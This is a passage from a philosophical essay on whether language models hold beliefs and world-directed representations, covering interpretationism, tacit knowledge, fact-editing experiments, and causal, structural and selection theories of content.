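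GPT-4's sensitivity to probability counts against the hypothesis that it had an exact, general method for decoding ciphers and could use it without extra help. It doesn't show that GPT-4 fails to represent the letters in a message. People who read smudged handwriting perceive letters, but they also tend to mistake an unusual name for a common one.

Researchers can also analyze the training goal to decide which representations to look for. *What Should Embeddings Embed?* argues that a good predictor's internal states should correspond to "predictive sufficient statistics", which are summaries of the earlier text that keep everything useful for predicting what comes next. In the example of the biased coins, the number of heads in a record of known length is such a summary. Researchers can then use a probe to check whether a model contains the summary.

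### Beliefs as patterns in behaviour

Interpretationists hold that a system has a belief if attributing that belief to it is the best way to make sense of what it does. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for predicting a system's behaviour by attributing beliefs to it. For example, we can suppose that a calculator knows arithmetic and predict that it will show 12 after we enter 7 + 5, whatever its circuits are like. On the interpretationist view, a system can have a belief without a matching internal state.

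Millière and Buckner describe two applications of this view to language models. Cappelen and Dever (2025) start from the everyday observation that models answer questions. They argue that answering a question involves having beliefs and intentions, so if we are justified in saying a model answered, we are also justified in saying it has them. They don't think we need evidence from inside the model for this.

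Lederman and Mahowald (2024) reach a similar position with a different argument. They hold that a model's words have meaning because the model takes them from text that people wrote. But models can also name new things, such as one part of a picture they have just drawn with keyboard characters. No earlier text gave that name its meaning, so the model seems to need an intention to refer to that part. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that it has this intention if attributing beliefs and intentions to it is the most workable way to explain its behaviour.

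Interpretationism has some explanatory power because a single belief can account for many answers. If we attribute to a model the belief that Dallas is in Texas, we can predict what it will say about the governor and capital of the city's state, and about the states next door. This works however the network produces its answers, even if it uses a collection of heuristics and no probe can find an internal state corresponding to the belief. The representational explanation doesn't guarantee such predictions, since a model might represent a fact and fail to use it.

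Interpretationism doesn't explain why the answers fit together. Block's imaginary Blockhead, which looks up each reply in a table, would give the same answers as a system with an internal map, so anyone who judges only by behaviour has to attribute the same beliefs to both. But moving Dallas to another state on the map would change every answer that depended on its location, while editing one entry in Blockhead's table would change only that reply. The representational explanation accounts for this difference.

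Behaviour is also weaker evidence of belief in a language model than in a person, as Herrmann and Levinstein point out. Economists can pay people to state their beliefs honestly. Suppose someone announces a probability $x$ that a statement is true, and receives $1-(1-x)^2$ dollars if it is true and $1-x^2$ dollars if it is false. If they really think the probability is $p$, they expect to receive

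$$
p\left[1-(1-x)^2\right] + (1-p)\left(1-x^2\right) = 1 - p + p^2 - (x-p)^2
$$

which is highest when $x=p$, so honesty pays best. A language model can't receive the money, and it is unclear whether it would want it. Since Herrmann and Levinstein made this argument, developers have connected models to tools and given them longer tasks, which provides more behaviour to interpret.

It is also hard to read a model's degree of confidence from its outputs. Millière and Buckner report Keeling and Street's (2025) argument that the confidence a model reports varies with the random choice of tokens, and that the probability of a token isn't a degree of belief in a statement. For example, a model might be certain that Paris is the capital of France but give "Paris" a low probability because it is about to begin its answer with "The". Ku and colleagues add that when researchers asked GPT-4 for the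 probability that an event would happen and the probability that it wouldn't, the two systematically failed to add up to 1. People's judgments deviate in similar ways, so this isn't a special reason to deny that models have beliefs, but interpreting either people or models as having perfectly consistent beliefs is an idealisation.

Interpretationism conflicts with the representational explanation only if its defenders say that attributing the right beliefs leaves nothing more to explain. Otherwise, representations may explain why the attributed beliefs predict behaviour so well.

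### Does every feature need its own direction?

Researchers can also expect too much of internal representations. According to the strong feature hypothesis, a network represents everything it uses in its computations as directions in its activations, and each direction stands for one feature that people can understand. If this were true, a complete list of the directions would describe everything the network does. Probes and sparse autoencoders provide good evidence that many features are represented as directions, but it doesn't follow that all of them are.

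A longer list of directions doesn't always bring more understanding. A network might represent coloured shapes with three directions for colours and three for shapes. A large enough sparse autoencoder might instead learn nine directions, one for each combination, such as "red circle" and "blue square". This list would describe the inputs well but hide that the network handles colour and shape separately. In the extreme case, the autoencoder could learn one direction for every training input, which would explain nothing.

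Some internal states may also have no counterpart in the text. A program that repeats a step uses a counter to determine when to stop. If a network contained a similar state, researchers might find no common topic among the texts that activated it, because the state would matter only within the calculation.

Dennett raised a more basic objection to the idea that everything a system knows must be written down somewhere inside it. If a chess program looks up a stored rule for how knights move, something still has to apply that rule. If applying each rule required looking up another, the program would never move. At some point it must do the right thing just because of how it works. Dennett called this kind of knowledge tacit representation, in which the program behaves in accordance with a rule that isn't written down inside it.

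A network can combine tacit rules with explicit representations. If jylin04 and colleagues are right, Othello-GPT uses many separate units to apply the rule for legal moves to its internal board, and no single state has to represent the rule. Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, distinguishes what a network's weights represent from what its activations represent. In Othello-GPT, the board is represented in the activations, and the rule, if the network represents it at all, is in the weights.

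If an ability is entirely tacit, researchers should find no direction for it and no single state whose removal destroys it. This prediction is hard to test, because a search can also miss a feature that is there. Tacit rules are compatible with the representational explanation as long as they operate on states that stand for features, as they seem to in Othello-GPT, but they limit what the explanation covers. For example, a chess engine may select a move because it searched thousands of continuations and most of them went well. The engine represents the positions it searched, but the reason it selected the move may not be stored anywhere.

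### Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome

Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, defends a more demanding idea of tacit knowledge, which she takes from the philosopher Martin Davies. It requires more than behaving as if one followed a rule, but less than storing the rule explicitly. If every cat in a program's pictures has both pointy ears and slit pupils, the program might tell cats from dogs as if it followed the rule "pointy ears mean cat", and equally as if it followed "slit pupils mean cat". We couldn't tell from its answers which rule guides it.

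Davies requires a "causal common factor", a part of the system that helps produce all the answers that depend on the same fact. "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to" should both lead to "Paris" through the same part. A network that had memorised each sentence would produce "Paris" through a separate part for each.

He also requires that the inputs and outputs have meanings, and that inputs with related meanings share a property that directs them to the common part. He thought neural networks failed the last condition, because the activations for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differ from those in "a cup of coffee". Budding replies that the activations don't need to be identical, only close enough for the network to treat them alike. This is a sensible change, but closeness alone doesn't guarantee that the network processes both inputs through the same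 part, so her case depends on interventions.

Her main evidence is a study of the model GPT-J by Meng and colleagues (2022). They disrupted the model's activations so that it no longer gave the right answer, then restored them piece by piece to see which ones brought it back. This pointed to the small networks in the middle layers. They then edited the weights there so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Such edits usually carried over to paraphrases and mostly left unrelated facts unchanged, as one would expect if the model used the same part each time it recalled a given fact.

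But Hase and colleagues (2023) found that edits in other places worked about as well, so the tracing method may not show where a model normally stores a fact. Budding acknowledges this and calls the evidence preliminary. A fact may also be spread over several layers.

Budding's account largely revives the representational explanation. If the common part produces a state that carries information about the tower's location, and the model uses that state in its answers, the state meets two of Harding's criteria. The edit shows that the state can also be wrong, which is the third. But Davies doesn't require anyone to be able to say what the common part stands for, so a network could have tacit knowledge in his sense without an identifiable representation of a feature. His standard is still stricter than Dennett's, because hundreds of separate units may together apply a rule without any common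 part.

The same test, damaging part of the model, would help show how it decodes shift ciphers. If the model has one method for all shifts and only adjusts the number of places, damaging that method should make it worse at shifts of 1, 3 and 13 alike. If it has memorised coded words for each shift, researchers should be able to damage its decoding of one shift without affecting the others. In either case, how often each shift appears in the training data could explain the model's accuracy.

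## Are the representations about the world or only about text?

Meng and colleagues edited GPT-J to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, which changed what it wrote about a tower it had encountered only in text. Suppose a language model has an internal state that becomes active when a prompt mentions Paris and makes "France" and "Seine" more likely. If researchers then replace this state with the corresponding one for Rome, "Italy" and "Tiber" become more likely instead. We could say that the original state stands for the city of Paris, or that it stands for the way people use the word "Paris", which is a pattern in text.

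Both descriptions predict the same result from the intervention. The model should now write "Italy" whether the states stand for cities, because Rome is in Italy, or for patterns of use, because texts about Rome often mention Italy. Claude 3.5 Haiku's change from Austin to Sacramento is ambiguous in the same way. To choose between the descriptions, we need a theory of content, which is an account of what makes a state about one thing rather than another.

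### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller (2020) imagined two English speakers stranded on neighbouring islands, who telegraph each other through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it learns the patterns in the signals. Then it cuts the cable and starts sending the replies itself.

Bender and Koller thought the octopus would eventually fail to reply convincingly, for instance when asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that language models often give plausible answers to such questions, so they consider an octopus that always replies convincingly. Its messages still seem to have no meaning of their own, since only the people on the islands connect "coconut" with coconuts. Good answers can't refute this version of the argument,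 because it already assumes them. Similarly, a model could answer every question about Paris and still have no state that is about the city.

Millière and Buckner summarise two other sceptics' reasons for this conclusion. Titus (2024) argues that sensitivity to statistical properties explains models' behaviour better than sensitivity to meaning does. On this view, once we know how "Paris" occurs with other words, adding that the Paris state is about a city explains nothing more. Butlin (2021) doubts that next-token prediction can give internal states functions that concern the world. Training kept the Paris state because it helped to predict tokens, and the predictive loss would stay the same if the Louvre burned down and nobody wrote about it.

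Goldstein and Levinstein say the octopus clearly carries information about the catapult, but they are unsure whether it has internal states with the right structure and history to represent one. They also suggest that a capable octopus could form hypotheses about what produces the messages, as scientists do about things too small to see. They cite the small transformers that tracked hidden Markov models as evidence that networks can do something similar, although those processes were very simple.

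### From the city to the activations

According to causal theories, a state is about whatever stands in the right causal relation to it. Paris has no direct effect on a language model, but it affects people, who write about it, and training on their texts shapes the model's activations. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that such a long chain may be enough for the activations to be about Paris. People also rely on indirect connections when they use a barometer to predict a storm. The storm doesn't cause the reading, but a fall in air pressure causes both.

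This reply shows that a model can carry information about Paris without seeing the city. However, everything else in the causal chain from the city to the model also affects the activations, including people's beliefs about Paris and the sentences they write. The theory has to explain why the model's internal state is about the city rather than one of these other causes.

An account of what an internal state is about also has to allow for mistakes. Millière and Buckner give the example of a frog whose brain state responds to flies and sometimes to bees. If the state is about whatever causes it, then it is about both flies and bees, and responding to a bee is never a mistake. Likewise, if a language model's state for Paris, France also becomes active during a story set in Paris, Texas, the state would be about both places, and the model would not have confused them.

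The philosopher Jerry Fodor proposed a solution, which Goldstein and Levinstein illustrate with a mule painted to look like a zebra. The mule can make us think of a zebra, but only because real zebras do, so the thought is about zebras. This might explain why the Paris state isn't about the town in Texas. But the same test seems to imply that the state is about the word "Paris" rather than the city. The city affects the state only through words, while the word would activate it even if the city had since changed its name. One could reply that the state also responds to "the French capital" and to the city's Chinese name, so no single word explains it. But a sceptic can answer that these expressions are used in similar ways.

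Some philosophers apply a causal theory to a model's words instead of its internal states. On Saul Kripke's theory, a name refers to something through a chain of speakers that goes back to the original naming. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) argue that models can belong to such chains, since people can refer to things they know very little about. Kripke required each speaker to intend to use the name as the previous one did, and models may be unable to have such intentions. Pepp (2025) drops this requirement and allows mechanical repetition to pass on reference. If she is right, "Paris" refers to Paris in a model's answer, but it also does in a recorded announcement at a railway station, so we can't infer from this kind of reference how the model chose the word.

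### Three cities and three colleagues

Structural theories start from the relations among internal states. A linear probe can recover a rough map of the world from Llama-2's internal states. On a structural theory, one state might stand for Paris because its relations to the states for London and Rome match Paris's relations to those cities.

Structure alone can't determine what an internal state refers to, because many things share the same structure. London and Paris are about 340 kilometres apart, Paris and Rome about 1,100, and London and Rome about 1,430. Three colleagues aged 30, 33 and 44 differ by 3, 11 and 14 years, which are nearly the same proportions. Three internal states arranged like the cities would therefore also mirror the colleagues' ages. Goldstein and Levinstein accept this limit and suggest combining structure with other conditions.

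Adding more cities would rule out the colleagues as an explanation, but not the pattern of use, because the statistics of how city names appear in text can contain much the same map.

Millière and Buckner add that a system must exploit the correspondence, meaning that its success must depend on it. This condition helps, but what a model exploits then depends on the task. For example, few texts mention two neighbouring towns together if a closed border separates them. A model that predicts which town a text will mention next exploits the structure of the text, so it does better if it represents the towns as far apart. A model that calculates the distance between them does better if it represents them as close together, because it exploits geography.

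Another option is to deny that meaning requires reference. Piantadosi and Hill (2022) note that "justice" and "perpetual motion machine" are meaningful although neither has a clear referent. In their view, such concepts get their meaning from their roles in a network of other concepts, which a model can learn from text. This is plausible for "justice", but Paris exists, and we can't determine whether a model's state is right about the city with a theory that leaves the city out.

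### Mollo and Millière's argument from selection

In selection theories, what a state is about also depends on its history. A heart pumps blood and makes noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping is why animals with hearts survived. Similarly, a state is about whatever its function is to track, and it can be wrong because it can fail to track it.

Coelho Mollo and Millière use this idea to argue that language models can represent the world. They distinguish five meanings of "grounding", including links between words and sensory images and links between words and other words. Only referential grounding, the connection between a representation and what it represents, matters for their problem. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, agrees with them on this point but considers the problem unsolved.

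The published version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), sets two conditions for referential grounding. An internal state must stand in a suitable causal and informational relation to something in the world. It must also have a history of selection that gave it the function of carrying that information. Coelho Mollo and Millière think the chain from the world through text meets the first condition. The second is harder to meet because of the problem Butlin raised.

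One reply is that a system can serve one function by performing another. A model's immediate function is to predict the next token, but in doing so it might serve a further function, such as describing a city accurately. Training selects for that further function if it preserves internal states because they help the model perform it.

Their main argument concerns preference fine-tuning. They imagine judges who compare pairs of answers only on truthfulness. Suppose one answer correctly places the Louvre on the right bank of the Seine and the other places it on the left. The judges prefer the first, so training makes such answers more likely and reinforces the internal states that help to produce them. Since success depends on where the Louvre is, these states acquire the function of tracking its location. On this account, a false answer can still result from a state that is about the Louvre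 but misrepresents its location.

Coelho Mollo and Millière make the more cautious claim that pretraining could, in some domains, select for states that track the world. There are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations, so a model can save capacity by tracking what different descriptions have in common. They offer Othello-GPT's internal board as evidence.

Othello-GPT supports the general idea, but it is a special case. Goldstein and Levinstein remark that the rules of Othello are essentially a language in which some moves are grammatical and others aren't. The list of moves also completely determines the board, so anyone who knows the rules can work out the position from the text. A computer program generated most of the games, so those games involved no physical discs. By contrast, no collection of sentences determines where the Louvre is, because every sentence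 could be false.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also conclude that a model needs neither images nor a body to represent the world, and that having them isn't enough. A model trained on photographs of Paris might have states that track only patterns of pixels.

### Do raters check the facts?

Unlike the imagined judges, who always recognise the truth, real raters often miss it. Training favours a false answer if most raters prefer it, as with the faulty proof, and favours neither answer if the question is so obscure that raters guess. Coelho Mollo and Millière partly allow for this by limiting their claim to areas where fine-tuning emphasises accuracy.

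A subtler problem is that careful raters reward answers that match reference books, even when the books are wrong. Suppose a bridge in Paris is 160 metres long, but the standard reference book gives its length as 150 metres. A conscientious rater looks it up and rewards "150". For most questions, the true answer and the accepted answer are the same, so we can say that training selected states either for tracking the truth or for tracking the contents of reference books.

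Selection theorists face a similar choice about toads, whose fly-detecting states also respond to small dark pellets. A toad that swallows a pellet gets no food, which is a reason to say that the states are for detecting food. A model, however, gets its full reward even when it gives the wrong length for the bridge.

Developers want true answers, and Millière and Buckner mention that designers' intentions might give an artificial system's states their functions. But Coelho Mollo and Millière want to show that a model's states have meaning independently of how people interpret them, and appealing to developers' intentions would hardly show that.

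The argument works better when the world itself determines the reward. If a robot has to lay a cable across the bridge and cuts 150 metres, the cable is too short, whatever figure the reference book gives. In a Brains Blog post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière mention recent robot models trained on images, language and movements together. At least some of these models' internal states survive training because they help the robot achieve a particular result.

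### Was the state already there?

The argument from preference fine-tuning also depends on this training having selected the state. But Du and colleagues found that post-training largely preserves a base model's representations of facts, so the Paris state probably existed before any rater saw an answer.

This alone doesn't defeat the argument, because selection can give an old trait a new function. Feathers may first have kept animals warm and only later helped them fly. In their blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière say the relevant states persist through fine-tuning because they carry useful information. But preference fine-tuning usually includes a penalty for departing from the original model, so the Paris state might survive only because nothing pushed the model to change it.

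Researchers could test this by fine-tuning two copies of a base model, one with raters who check facts about Paris and the other with raters who judge only politeness. If the Paris state survived equally well in both copies and influenced their answers equally, its usefulness for telling the truth would not explain its survival. If it had more influence in the first copy, that would be evidence that fine-tuning had selected how the model uses it. Du and colleagues compared models before and after post-training, but that comparison can't distinguish between these possibilities.

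A selection theory also has the odd consequence that the Paris state might be about the use of a word before fine-tuning and about a city afterwards, even if it affects the model's answers in exactly the same way both times. No experiment on the finished model could detect the difference. A selection history may explain why a model has a state, but it doesn't help explain how that state produces a particular answer.

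### A copy of the human picture

An intermediate view is that language models capture people's picture of the world rather than the world itself. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) defends the related position that a model's grounding comes from "human world-directed practice, sedimented in language". Any reference a model achieves therefore derives from ours, even though training turns it into internal structures that affect the model's output.

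The bridge example shows why prediction might produce such a picture. Suppose 90% of texts copy the figure of 150 metres from the reference book, and the other 10%, written by surveyors, give 160. A model that can't distinguish the two kinds of text minimises its expected loss, at 0.47 bits, by giving the figures probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If the model can recognise surveyors' reports, its loss on the figure can fall to zero. Training thus rewards a model for tracking who believes what about the bridge, and the actual length matters only because it affects what the surveyors write.

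Research on colour words fits this view. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, Abdou and colleagues (2021) found that the similarities between text-only models' states for colour words partly match those that people perceive between the colours. People see violet as fairly close to red, although they are at opposite ends of the visible spectrum. A model whose states match human judgments here has learned how colours look to people.

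Musker and Pavlick (2023) found something similar for everyday objects when they asked GPT-4 whether various objects counted as, for example, a mop. Like people, GPT-4 gave more weight to an object's physical structure and the way someone used it than to its maker's purpose. The category "mop" exists because people clean floors, so this too is part of how people understand the world.

A representation learned from text can still be about the world. If a tourist copies a friend's map of Paris, the copy is still a map of Paris, and if it leaves out a street, it is wrong about the city. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that people learn about quarks and ancient cities from others. We don't conclude that their beliefs are only about what physicists and historians say.

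The two views disagree about what counts as an error. Suppose the accepted length of a bridge is 150 metres, but that figure is wrong. A model's state that encodes 150 metres is correct as a record of the accepted figure but wrong as a representation of the bridge. Coelho Mollo and Millière raise a third possibility, that the contents of models' states may not match human concepts. For example, a state thought to represent Paris might track something like "places that travel articles praise", for which people have no single word.

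### Is anything gained by saying "about"?

In a comment on the 2026 blog post, Wolfgang Stegemann objects to the whole project, arguing that no causal relation can amount to meaning. He says meaning comes from the people who write the training texts, set the goals and interpret the results. A thermometer, he argues, varies with temperature without understanding it, and more complicated causes make no difference in principle. However, Coelho Mollo and Millière say they are not claiming that language models understand anything.

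Another commenter, Wojciech Kryszak, raises a related objection that is harder to answer. Engineers also adjust the internal states of a simple controller, such as one that keeps an oven at a steady temperature, until it works well. If being selected for guiding successful behaviour is enough to make a state a representation, the controller seems to represent the temperature. We could instead describe both the controller and the language model as signals and their effects, without saying that any state is about anything.

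Goldstein and Levinstein face the same problem with robot vacuum cleaners and reply that a system can meet the conditions for representation to a greater or lesser degree. This seems right, and it suggests that talk of content is more useful when one state has many effects. An oven controller has one task, and we can easily list what it does at each temperature. If a single state in a language model affects answers about Paris's museums, trains and weather, saying that it stands for Paris sums up these effects and lets us predict new ones. But we could also predict nearly all of them by saying that it stands for the way people use the word "Paris".

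Whether the representations are about the world or only about text matters more when we explain why the answers are true. Suppose a model's states track only what people write about Paris. We can still explain its correct answer about the Louvre, because what people write about the Louvre is correct. This explanation depends on the texts being accurate, so we should expect the model to repeat mistakes that nearly all of them share, such as a wrong length for the bridge.

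A model might do better by combining evidence. Suppose its texts usually repeat a published figure for the length of a bridge, but several travel diaries mention that crossing it takes 200 steps, and the model has learned that a typical step is about 0.8 metres. If the model answers that the bridge is about 160 metres long instead of giving the published figure, repetition of the usual figure can't explain the answer. An internal state that represents the bridge's length, and that the model also uses to estimate how much time a parade needs to cross, would explain it much better.

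Astra's solutions to open Erdős conjectures are an even clearer case of going beyond what people have written. But the causal theories do little to explain how a representation could be about a number, because numbers, unlike Paris, don't cause anyone to write about them.
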